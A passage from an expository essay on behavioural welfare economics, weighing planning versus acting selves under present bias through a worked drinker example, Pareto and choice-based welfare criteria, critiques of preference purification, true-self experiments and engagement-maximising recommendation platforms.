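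Agreeing on a theory of personal identity might not do much to settle which self has authority. Under any of these theories, the man who plans on Thursday and the man who drinks on Friday are almost certainly the same person, so neither has a stronger claim. His craving is as much a part of his psychology as his plan is. He could tell a story about learning restraint, which supports the plan, or one about never letting his friends down, which supports the drinking. Preferring the plan because it is more rational requires a standard of rationality, which a theory of personal identity doesn't provide.

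### Reading β as an error

Calling the pattern "present bias" assumes that the planner is right. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that the quasi-hyperbolic formula describes what people choose and is equally consistent with other labels. Perhaps people are happiest when they live in the moment, but over-intellectualise when they make plans. In that case 0.6 is the correct weight for Saturday, the evening is worth 1.6, and the man makes his mistake on Thursday, when he treats Friday's pleasure as no more urgent than Saturday's pain.

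They raise the possibility that some economists favour the long-run reading because they are successful workaholics who impose their own values on everyone else. They call this "type-A paternalism". It might explain why those economists hold the view, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

They also distinguish four complaints about a choice. A person may misunderstand what he can do, misunderstand what will follow, fail to pick the option that best serves his aims, or have the wrong aims. The drinker understands his options and their consequences. Calling him weak-willed is the third complaint, and it assumes that he still has Thursday's aims on Friday. If his aims have changed, his choice serves them well, and the critic is objecting to the aims themselves.

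Siding with the planner therefore requires assuming that the pull of the present is not part of what the man values. The long-run criterion also assumes that discounting by δ is part of what he values, while discounting by β is not. Siding with the acting self requires assuming that the pull is part of what he values, and that neither his earlier plan nor Saturday's suffering justifies overriding it. His choices are consistent with either set of assumptions.

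Other evidence can sometimes show that one of the selves is mistaken. Bernheim and Taubinsky count a choice as a mistake if the person misreads the available information when making it, but would read it correctly and choose differently in another setting. They think some of addicts' choices qualify. In addiction, a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards malfunctions, so the sight of a familiar bar can make an addict expect too much pleasure. If the man were an alcoholic who expected 10 from the evening and got 7, the evening would be worth 7 − 8.4 = −1.4 to him on Friday, and going out would be a mistake even by the acting self's standard. But this mechanism is specific to addiction, and a man who gets the 10 he expected hasn't made that mistake.

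## Views that give every self a say

Some economists and philosophers look for a rule that takes account of both the planning self and the acting self, rather than choosing between them. The most cautious is the Pareto rule, which economists usually apply to groups of people. Applied to selves, it counts one course of life as better than another if no self ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. The rule doesn't require comparing the strength of different selves' preferences.

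The drawback is that selves often disagree. The drinker's Thursday and Friday selves disagree whenever the harm from the hangover is between 10 and 16.7. Including Saturday's self can widen this range, because it approves of the evening only if the harm is less than 10w, where w is the weight it gives to Friday's pleasure.

| Weight (w) on past pleasure | All three selves favour going out | The selves disagree | All three favour staying in |
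|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hangover below 10 | 10 to 16.7 | Above 16.7 |
| 0.6 | Hangover below 6 | 6 to 16.7 | Above 16.7 |
| 0 | Never | Anything up to 16.7 | Above 16.7 |

The actual hangover of 14 falls in the middle column in every row. If Saturday's self ignores the past, it would block a wonderful evening to avoid even the mildest headache. Nobody can infer w from the man's choices either, because nothing he chooses on Saturday can change what he did on Friday.

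### Ranking options by choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, compare choices instead of selves, so they don't have to guess at feelings about the past. They call x unambiguously chosen over y, and count it as better, if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, Bernheim and Rangel leave the two unranked.

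Labelling each option with the date of the choice would remove the conflict between a person's choices at different times, but Bernheim and Rangel reject this because it would make those choices useless to anyone deciding for that person. For example, an adviser can give someone an evening out, but not an evening out that the person chose for themselves on Thursday.

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) explains why he defines welfare by choice instead of looking for the aims behind it. Suppose someone splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid guilt. She might be happier if somebody else gave her the whole prize. But she would feel just as guilty about choosing to have that imposed, so no choice of hers could reveal whether she would be.

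The criterion never ranks options in a circle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If someone offered the man all three, he couldn't choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. He would choose nothing, which contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that he always chooses something from any finite set of options.

The criterion can still leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose he picks A from A and B, B from B and C, C from A and C, and A from all three. The criterion then ranks A above B and B above C, but it doesn't rank A against C because he has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no criterion can rank such pairs without sometimes ranking an option he chose below another he could have had.

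For a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent, they work out exactly which plans the criterion ranks. Let a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on be the utilities that plan A gives in each period, and b₁, b₂, b₃ those of plan B, with zero for having nothing. If every possible choice counts, A is better than B exactly when

a₁ + βδa₂ + (βδ)²a₃ + … > b₁ + βδb₂ + βδ²b₃ + …

The right-hand side is plan B's value to the first self. The left-hand side discounts plan A more heavily than the first self does, because it applies β again at every step. A plan can therefore be better by this criterion only if the first self prefers it.

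The sophisticated woman with one cinema coupon shows why the criterion is harsh. With a β of ½, she saw the film worth 3 on the first Saturday instead of the one worth 13 three weeks later. Since she chose the earlier film when the later one was available, the criterion can't rank the later one above it. The formula is consistent with this, because 13 × (½)³ is about 1.6, which is less than 3.

Yet all her selves would rather see the last film, so the Pareto rule ranks the two films. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't, since it counts a choice she made only because she couldn't trust herself. The problem grows with the delay. If β is 0.95 and each period lasts a day, a benefit 30 days away keeps only about a fifth of its value on the left-hand side. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

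### Discarding suspect choices

The criterion ranks more options if fewer choices count, so Bernheim and Rangel consider which choices to discard. Their clearest case is the American visitor to Britain who looks only left before stepping into the road. He has misread his situation, and his choices when he notices the traffic are a better guide to what he wants. The drinker hasn't misread his situation, so this reason for discarding a choice doesn't apply to him.

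Bernheim and Rangel also consider discarding choices made in stages and keeping only those in which a person settles a whole plan at once. The film-goer's choice of the worst film then no longer counts, and the last film ranks above it. But this gives the first self far more power, because no later self can choose between plans that differ in what has already happened. They prove that in an ordinary saving problem, the only unbeaten plan is the first self's favourite.

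In the drinker's case, a small change to the options is enough to exclude the later self. Suppose that staying in on Friday comes with a slightly better lunch on Thursday. Friday's self can never choose between this package and an evening out with the ordinary lunch, because lunch is already over. Thursday's self can, and it chooses the package. By the narrower criterion, the package is therefore unambiguously better, even though Friday's self would still rather go out.

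Bernheim and Rangel see this result as a new way to justify the judgements behind the long-run criterion. But it justifies them only for someone who already thinks choices made in stages are suspect. Someone who thinks the planner is the one making the mistake could instead discard every choice made in advance, and would then conclude that the drinker should go out.

### When all the selves prefer the first plan

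The Pareto rule becomes more useful when the same temptation recurs. Caliendo and Findley imagine a tree that bears one fruit a day. A fruit is worth ½ if the owner eats it the same day and 1 if she lets it ripen until the next. She has β = 0.4 and no other discounting, so a ripe fruit tomorrow is worth only 0.4 to her today. She therefore eats the unripe fruit every day, although before the first day she would have preferred to let each one ripen.

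The first day's self is the obstacle to agreement, because it has to go without fruit. If the tree lasts two days, this self gets 0.4 from waiting and 0.5 from giving in. Each extra day adds 0.4 × (1 − ½) = 0.2 to the advantage of waiting, so with three days it gets 0.8 from waiting and 0.7 from giving in. The later selves also gain from waiting, because each eats a ripe fruit that its predecessor left on the tree. Every self therefore prefers waiting to giving in if the tree lasts at least three days.

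The threshold rises to 11 days if β is 0.1. If unripe fruit is worth ¾, the thresholds are 6 days for a β of 0.4 and 29 days for a β of 0.1. All these thresholds hold however much the selves care about the past, as long as every self gives a past meal less weight than a present one.

Caliendo and Findley find similar thresholds for a person who eats a cake bit by bit. With logarithmic utility and β between 0.2 and 0.8, all the selves prefer the first plan once there are enough occasions for eating. The number needed is between four and nine, depending on β and the weight on past meals. With β at 0.8, δ at 0.95 and a cake that has to last a week, the first day's self would give up 0.85 per cent of the cake to make the plan binding. The last day's self would give up about 34 per cent if it ignores the past.

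These results assume that the person is sophisticated and that her selves care about one another's meals. They also compare the first plan only with giving in every day. Suppose the tree lasts four days and β is 0.4. The first day's self most prefers to eat that day's fruit at once and wait from then on, and this plan also makes every self better off than giving in every day. The self before the first day still prefers to wait every time, so the Pareto rule can't choose between the two plans. The selves' agreement that she should stop giving in doesn't extend to letting the first self decide how.

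The agreement also depends on each self benefiting from the patience of the one before. The drinker's Friday selves don't, because the hangovers all fall on Saturdays. Suppose he has a series of Fridays and can either go out on all of them or stay in on all of them. On the last Friday, staying in leaves him 1.6 worse off, and he has no later Fridays to gain from. If that self ignores the past, it prefers going out every week, however many weeks there are.

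### Paying a self to abstain

A self that loses from a restriction might accept it if another self compensated it. Rasmusen studies this in a model where a smoker has an income in each period and can't borrow against the next period's income. The same reasoning applies to the drinker if a unit of spending is worth 1 to him on any day and there is no interest. Suppose the government stops him from going out on Friday, but gives him 12 extra units to spend that day and takes 12 from him on Saturday.

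| Self | Goes out | Stays in, with the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4 | 0.6 × (12 − 12) = 0 |
| Friday | 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6 | 12 − 0.6 × 12 = 4.8 |
| Saturday, ignoring the past | −14 | −12 |

All three selves gain, and any payment between 4 and 14 would have the same effect. In Rasmusen's model, such a payment exists whenever the harm divided by the pleasure exceeds 1 + r, where r is the interest rate. Here 14/10 is 1.4, so the transfer would work at any rate below 40 per cent. Rasmusen mentions a voluntary version from 2004, a licence that smokers could buy. The licence would impose high cigarette taxes on the buyer's future self but pay that self a lump sum that left it better off overall.

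The argument works only if the person spends all his money as it arrives. If he could borrow freely, an earlier self would already have spent Saturday's income, and Saturday's self would have nothing to pay with. If he were saving, he would already value another unit on Saturday as much as one on Friday, so moving money back to Friday wouldn't tempt him. Rasmusen finds that a payment from an earlier self, such as Thursday's, can then still justify a ban, but only within a narrow range and only if the person is present biased.

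If the person can't borrow and doesn't want to save, the argument applies even when his preferences are consistent. Suppose the man discounts exponentially with δ = 0.6. On Thursday the evening out is worth 6 − 5.04 = 0.96, so he plans to go, and on Friday he goes. The ban and the transfer would still benefit all three selves, because the ban helps Saturday's self and the transfer is in effect a loan that helps Friday's. Someone who thinks consistent people should be left alone has to reject either this use of the Pareto rule or the idea that a consistent person has separate selves to protect.

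Without the payment, the ban leaves Friday's self worse off by 1.6. Economists often approve of a policy if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Rasmusen doubts that the possibility of compensation is a good enough reason. He imagines Smith, who has a dog and would prefer a cat, and Jones, who has a cat and would prefer a dog. Swapping the animals would please both men. But if Smith sends his dog over and Jones keeps the cat, Smith has no pet, Jones has two that fight, and both men are worse off.

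### Selves that look back

Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, add up the utilities of the selves instead of requiring the selves to agree. They start by observing that people seem to discount the past as well as the future. Most of us would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than do it this evening.

Suppose there are two dates, with utilities u₁ and u₂. The earlier self values them at u₁ + δu₂, and the later self at bu₁ + u₂, where b is its weight on the past. If a planner counts the later self a times as much as the earlier one, the total is

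(1 + ab)u₁ + (δ + a)u₂.

The planner therefore gives the second date (δ + a)/(1 + ab) times the weight of the first. This ratio is greater than δ whenever b is less than 1/δ, and in that case giving the later self any weight makes the best plan more patient than the one the earlier self would choose. With δ = 0.9 and equal weights on the selves, the ratio is 1 if b is also 0.9, and 1.9 if the later self ignores the past (b = 0).

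The condition on b is easy to meet. b would have to equal 1/δ for a person's selves never to disagree about the past. At δ = 0.9 a year, a woman of thirty would then care 17 times as much about an apple she ate when she was three as about the one she is eating now. Caplin and Leahy conclude that even the consistent, exponential discounter in textbooks has selves in conflict. They say that economists who maximise her utility as she sees it at the start are accepting a "dictatorship of the present". Caplin and Leahy think governments should favour saving and conservation, preferably through subsidies that leave people free to choose.

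Giving every self equal weight does not give every date equal weight. If all the selves count equally and discount both past and future by a factor of 0.9 a year, the middle years of life get the most weight because more selves are close to them. If selves ignore the past, a planner who wants to weight every date equally has to give the first self a weight of 1 and each later self a weight of only 1 − δ, where δ is the yearly discount factor. When δ is 0.95, giving each later self just a twentieth of the first self's weight removes all discounting from the plan.

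It is less clear what the planner is adding up. A self's utility might be the happiness it feels that day, including happiness from anticipation and memory. A holiday then counts several times because the person enjoys it several times. But utility might only describe how the self ranks its options. The sum is then more like a count of votes, and it isn't obvious that a self's bias towards its own date should count as one. Caplin and Leahy allow for both readings.

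### Weighing one self against another

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a similar sum as a guide for a person making her own decisions. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he is less concerned with impatience than with deeper changes in values, such as those that follow a new career or the birth of a child. To evaluate a possible life, the person asks how much utility her past, present and future selves in that life would assign to it. She multiplies each answer by a weight for that self and adds up the results. If she doesn't know how her options will turn out, she picks the one with the highest expected total.

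If Saturday's self gives past pleasure a weight of 0.6, it values the evening out at 0.6 × 10 − 14 = −8. If the three selves count equally, the total is −2.4 + 1.6 − 8 = −8.8, so the drinker should stay in. He should go out only if Friday's self counts more than 6.5 times as much as each of the others.

This method can compare any two plans, which the Pareto rule can't, but its answer depends on the weights. Caplin and Leahy point out that in an ordinary saving problem, every plan the Pareto rule doesn't rule out is best under some set of weights. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires one particular set. He allows a person to favour the selves she is most closely connected with, and argues that she owes some weight to past selves that made sacrifices for her.

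If each self can reset the weights, the original conflict can return. Friday's self could give itself seven times the weight of the others and go out. A planner acting for the man faces a milder version of this problem, since on Friday the planner may see no point in still counting Thursday's self. Caplin and Leahy show that a planner who drops past selves in this way keeps to his plan only if he chose the weights to ensure that he would.

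The sum also requires a common scale. If we multiply all of Friday's utilities by 10, they still fit Friday's choices equally well, but the total becomes −2.4 + 16 − 8 = 5.6, so the man should go out. His choices on each day don't show which scale is right. The Pareto rule avoids this problem because it uses only each self's ranking.

A defender of the sum could reply that selves are easier to compare than strangers because they have so much in common, so we could find something that matters equally to two of them and use it as a unit. But present bias makes it hard to say what matters equally. If we assume that a headache is equally bad for whichever self is having it, Saturday's figure stays at −8. We could instead assume that every self minds Saturday's headache equally. The other selves discount it by 40 per cent, so we would have to scale Saturday's numbers down to match theirs. The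 −8 would become −4.8, and Friday's self would need only 4.5 times the others' weight to get its way.

The result also depends on how many selves are counted. The three so far are the ones nearest the evening. Each earlier day's self also values the evening at −2.4, as does each later day's self if it gives the past a weight of 0.6. Including a week on either side of Friday raises the weight that Friday's self would need from 6.5 to 24.5 times that of each of the others. Counting one self per hour instead of one per day would change this figure again, and would also change the size of a majority.

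We could weight each self by how long it lasts, so that splitting an hour in two makes no difference to the total. But the length of a period also affects what the selves want. Suppose the evening lasts five hours and gives 2 units of pleasure an hour. If "now" means the whole evening, going out is worth 1.6 to Friday's self. If it means the current hour, the man discounts the other four hours as well, and going out is worth 2 + 0.6 × 8 − 0.6 × 14 = −1.6 when he has to decide, so he stays in and the conflict between his selves disappears.

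Caliendo and Findley's thresholds are open to the same objection. With β = 0.5 and no weight on the past, a person who eats her cake in three daily portions has too few selves for them all to prefer the first plan. If she decides twice a day, she has six selves, and they all prefer it. How often she decides is a fact about her, but it is hard to establish when she could eat the cake at any time. Experiments might also show how long "now" lasts for her, but they couldn't show how much weight each of her selves should have.

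## The view that there is no true preference to recover

Economists who set β to 1 follow a common practice in behavioural economics. They treat some of a person's choices as mistakes, work out what she would have chosen without the mistakes, and call the result her real preference. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that there is often no such preference to find. They think economists who follow this practice model a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, where the inner agent has consistent preferences but hunger, inattention or weak will stops the person from acting on them.

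In a 1990 experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just received the mug as a gift wanted $7.12 to give it up. Having just been given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

### What a person without limitations would choose

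Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler wanted to steer people towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues ask what that would mean for Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations.

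SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could apply a correct formula for weighing health against pleasure if there were one, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. Without one, he may be unable to rank the cake and the fruit by reasoning, and he will still feel drawn to whichever is at the front. He breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

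If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit. We couldn't know which ranking he would invent, and it would be odd to call it Joe's.

So an economist who calls Joe's choice an error has to assume that Joe could have reasoned his way to a stable ranking if nothing had interfered. Infante and colleagues object that economists describe the interference in detail but never the reasoning. Psychologists can explain Joe's choice by where his attention goes, and calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to their explanation.

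Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect that the deliberate system 2 could produce a complete and consistent ranking by itself. Psychologists think it evolved later than the impulsive system 1, and it may mainly help when system 1 gets stuck. This is a problem for economists who might identify the inner agent with system 2, much as Peysakhovich did.

Proponents of this view accept that people make mistakes. Someone who pays more than she needs to for the same electricity has made one, because she could compare the suppliers by price, whatever she thinks of them. There is no comparable standard for ranking cake and fruit.

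### A bias without a false belief

The drinker with β = 0.6 is a hard case for anyone who wants to recover true preferences by removing errors. He already knows that Saturday's hangover will have a disutility of 14, and on Friday he still prefers to go out. More information, attention or intelligence would not change that preference.

That leaves complete self-control, the ability to act on one's own judgement of what is best. It would keep him at home only if he still judged on Friday that he should stay in, and his β doesn't show whether he does.

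Infante and colleagues examine a similar correction for choices about risk. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Someone who maximises expected utility could not have both preferences. If nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2.5 million a utility of v, the first preference requires 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v is below 1.1. The second requires 0.1v > 0.11, so v is above 1.1.

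In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a correction for use by professionals, such as a doctor who has to decide for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits a model in which the patient gives distorted weights to probabilities, then removes the distortion. This treats the patient as if she had false beliefs about the odds. But people in these experiments have just heard the odds and could repeat them correctly. Similarly, the drinker acts on Friday as if the badness of the hangover would be 8.4, but he would say 14 if a friend asked.

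Infante and colleagues would accept such a repair, which they call regularisation, if economists didn't claim that it recovers true preferences. A doctor who has to decide may need a consistent set of preferences, just as a statistician mapping unemployment may need to assign one address to a person with two homes. An adviser could likewise set the drinker's β to 1, as long as she didn't claim to have discovered what he wants.

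*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by separating how well a person reasons from how well her preferences fit together. An adviser can hold a person to a standard of coherence without assuming that any process in her mind would have met it. This avoids positing an inner agent, but coherence alone can't settle the drinker's case, because he would be coherent whether he wanted to stay in on both days or go out on both.

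### Purified preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification but doesn't claim that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. He argues that people mostly know and care about their own interests, so their preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits them, and better evidence once we set aside those that rest on false beliefs or lapses. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss Hausman's version of Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, without imagining another agent inside him.

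Infante and colleagues reply by adding detail to Joe's case. Suppose he also values small pleasures and thinks a person can stick too rigidly to his resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. In the cafeteria, he would regret having brought only enough money for fruit. He has no false beliefs in either place and cares about the same things in both, but he weighs them differently. If we asked him which setting brings out his true self, his answer might depend on where he was at the time.

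The reply shows that Joe's regret in front of the mirror isn't enough to establish a true preference, but not that evidence of this kind is always weak. A smoker who has spent years and a lot of money trying to quit, and who says he wants to quit even while he is smoking, gives us much stronger evidence than Joe does. Hausman needs only cases like the smoker's, because he doesn't claim that every pair of options has a true ranking.

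### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, wants economists to stop asking how well people's preferences are satisfied. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* explains his alternative, which is that people should have the opportunity, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on at that moment. An economist who applies this criterion needs no theory about which preferences are true.

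Sugden accepts that people can use their opportunities to harm themselves. In *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable* (2007), he proposes a principle under which the opportunity to take a series of individually reasonable steps has positive value, even if the person's inconsistency leads to a clear loss. The naive gym-goer, for example, pays for a membership that she never uses. She does what she prefers each time, and on Sugden's principle, having the opportunity is good for her.

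The criterion is harder to apply to someone who wants fewer opportunities. Suppose the drinker asks a friend on Thursday to hide his wallet until Saturday. If the friend agrees, the drinker can't do what he wants on Friday, and if the friend refuses, he doesn't get the restriction he asked for on Thursday. Under a literal reading of the criterion, he loses either way.

Sugden's view of the person supports leaving the wallet where it is. He rejects the picture of several selves and describes a continuing agent who regards the preferences he will act on in future as his own, even if he now wishes they were different. On this view, the drinker is asking to lose an opportunity that he himself will want to use, not to be protected from somebody else. He remains free to hide the wallet himself, but his wish gives a government little reason to close the bar.

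Many smokers who want to quit would find this unhelpful. Hausman observes that people with every opportunity may still choose badly, so concern for their welfare will compete with concern for their opportunities. Sugden defends putting opportunity first on contractarian grounds, looking for principles that each citizen could accept as being in their own interest. He addresses his recommendations to those citizens, whereas most welfare economists imagine advising a benevolent planner. But a citizen who expects to be tempted might reasonably want the agreement to include help with commitment.

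*On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Sugden's criticisms don't justify such a radical change, because they don't undermine Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which relies on choices that never conflict.

### Judgements that people make only when asked

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, agrees with the critics that true preferences are probably a fiction. At any moment, he writes, he may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sensation of how well he is doing. He combines these feelings into one judgement only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weight he gives to each may depend on the circumstances.

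Bernheim still thinks that choices can guide assessments of welfare, because he defines a mistake without referring to a hidden ranking. Suppose Norma must pick one of two closed boxes. The red box contains apples and the yellow box contains pears, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow one contains bananas. She likes bananas best and pears least, so she picks yellow. Bernheim calls her judgement about the boxes indirect, because she wants a box only for what is in it, and her judgement about the fruit direct. Her choice of box is a mistake because she misunderstood what it would lead to, and we can check this by letting her look inside.

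Bernheim would defer to people's direct judgements, and to their indirect judgements when they understand the consequences. If those judgements conflict, he leaves the conflict unresolved. For example, if someone's lowest selling price for an object is $3 in one setting and $5 in another, and she understands the choice in both, then the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

By this test, the naive gym-goer's purchase is a mistake like Norma's, but the drinker's evening out is not, because he knows what will follow. Bernheim's approach gives no reason to discard either of the drinker's choices, so the evening out remains unranked.

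If people construct their judgements on demand, it may seem arbitrary to rely on their choices rather than their answers about how happy they are. Bernheim replies that economists evaluate options in order to select one, and people do the same when they choose. A question about happiness may prompt a narrower judgement. Norma might say at a party that she would be happier with wine, but choose soda because she has to drive home. Answers also depend on what people like to admit. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they often rated their past happiness that low.

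### A presumption in favour of informed choices

Sunstein (2020) doubts that direct judgements can be relied on so heavily. Norma wants an apple because she expects it to be a good snack, and she wants a good snack as part of a good day. If we describe her aims broadly enough, nearly everything she chooses is a means to a good life, and an outsider could overrule almost any choice while claiming to respect her direct judgement. Sunstein also thinks people can be wrong about their ends, as when they accept an early death for too little in return.

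He proposes instead that outsiders presume each person is the best judge of what will promote her own well-being, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases. They may set this presumption aside if her choices would clearly make her life go badly. He offers it as a rule that people could accept even if they disagree about what welfare is.

One of Sunstein's examples is Susan, who passes over a hybrid car that would have saved her a lot of money, because present bias makes her give too little weight to future fuel bills. He has a strong case if she didn't know how much she would save. But suppose she knew, and had no other reason to prefer the ordinary car. Her choice then differs from the drinker's only in that the later loss is in money. To say that the presumption doesn't cover her choice, we have to count present bias as a defect in her judgement,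 which Infante and colleagues dispute. Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics*, says that error correction, as these economists use the idea, "is not philosophically coherent".

### What observers take to be the true self

Even if economists can't define a person's true preference, ordinary people seem to recognise one. In the first study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), participants considered people whose behaviour had changed, for better or worse, and judged how far the change reflected each person's true self. They were more likely to see the true self in changes for the better.

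Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the work and found this pattern again. According to FORRT's database entry *Value Judgments and the True Self*, when participants had to pick one answer, whether the change was good or bad accounted for 39 per cent of the relevant variation in the original answers (95 per cent confidence interval 25 to 51) and 20 per cent in the replication (16 to 23). The replicated effect is still substantial, but only about half as large as the first estimate.

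In a second study, Newman and colleagues found that the verdict also depends on the observer's own moral values. Given the same information about a man who is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong, liberals were more likely to assign the attraction to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to assign the belief.

*Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe 2024) casts doubt on Frankfurt's idea that a person's own view of his desires shows which of them are truly his. Knobe describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. They may be responding to her wish, as Frankfurt would suggest, or they may think that heroin is bad. Knobe compares her with a reversed case and argues that the wish isn't what matters to people's judgments. His argument concerns how observers judge Sandra,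 so Frankfurt could still be right about what she ought to identify with.

The experiments also bear on the human judgments that Evans and colleagues used as a benchmark for their algorithm. About half of the judges thought that an agent who had mostly eaten donuts preferred the vegetarian café. Some may have reasoned from the detour the agent took on its one trip to the café. Others may have thought that vegetarian food was the better choice and assumed that the agent really preferred it. We can't distinguish these explanations because the tempting food was also the less healthy one. A better test would include an agent who plans to eat donuts with friends but keeps being drawn into a salad bar. If judges sided with the plan less often in that case, their own values would explain part of the original result.

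*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014) reports five experiments in which people's belief in a virtuous true self affected their judgements about what an agent valued and whether the agent had shown weakness of will. Researchers need to make the same judgements when they ask whether Alice gave in to temptation. The effect might be weaker for lunch, which is a less moral matter than the cases Newman and colleagues used.

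If researchers trained one algorithm to match liberal judges and another to match conservative ones, the two could attribute opposite preferences to the same man. Averaging the judges' answers would make the result depend on who was in the sample. Even unanimous judges might agree only because they share a value that the man rejects. Judges are a safer standard for questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's values, such as whether Alice knew that the nearer donut shop was open.

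## Online platforms that read engagement as preference

Online platforms infer what people want from behaviour on a far larger scale than the researchers discussed so far. They rank posts and videos by engagement, meaning what users click on, reply to, share or keep watching. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that such rankings rely on revealed preference, because they treat engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

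Platforms also earn money from attention, which gives them a reason to keep users longer than is good for the users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, set that motive aside. They imagine a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it out of kindness, while the guest hopes the host will take it away.

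### How longer sessions can leave a user worse off

In the model, a user looks at one item after another. Like the dual-self agents described earlier, she has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2.

- After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p. If it does, she takes the next item before system 2 can intervene. Otherwise system 2 decides whether she stays.
- While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v̄ to it on average. After each item it loses interest with probability 1 − q, and any further items are worth nothing to it.
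- Each item takes up time that she could have spent on something else worth W.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, the user would like to leave but can't until system 1 lets go. She takes at least one unwanted item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, so the average number is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). Each of these items costs her W. The utility of a visit to system 2 is therefore

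(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the average length of a session is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether she opens the app. It is sophisticated, so it takes system 1's behaviour into account. She visits only if the first expression isn't negative, meaning that she gains at least as much from the items she wants as she loses from the unwanted ones.

The table sets W at 1 and v̄ at 1.5.

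| p | q | Average session, in items | Utility to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 13 | 5 |

Suppose the platform starts with p at 0.5 and tries new content. If the new content raises p to 0.75, sessions grow from 11 items to 13 and the user's utility falls from 4 to 2. If it raises q to 0.917 instead, sessions also grow to 13 items, but her utility rises from 4 to 5. The platform sees the same increase in both cases. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p passes 0.833, when the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves system 2 with zero utility.

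In the model, p is the moreishness of the content, and a higher p isn't always bad, since people may also value content that is hard to put down. Suppose v̄ rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1, and q stays at 0.9. Utility peaks at about 9.7, when p is 0.68 and sessions average 12 items. But a platform that maximised session length would raise p to 0.93, where sessions average 24 items and utility is back to zero.

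Engagement can be misleading even when system 1 plays no part. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone's interest when one short video would have taught her the same thing. If p is 0, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 and reducing v̄ from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the session to 20 items but lowers utility from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that produces the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available content, it has either a higher p, or a higher q and a lower v̄. Maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

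These claims about what is good for the user all assume, as Kleinberg and colleagues openly do, that system 2's preferences are her actual ones. In their model, system 1 also gets utility from the items, but they leave it out of the total. Suppose that the pleasure she gets from each item she takes on impulse does count, and is worth 1.2. Each extra item at a p of 0.75 would then add 0.2 to her utility instead of subtracting 1, and the platform would be right to prolong her visit. One can't tell from the platform's records whether that pleasure should count, just as one couldn't tell from the drinker's choices whether he should go out on Friday.

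### Evidence from phones and feeds

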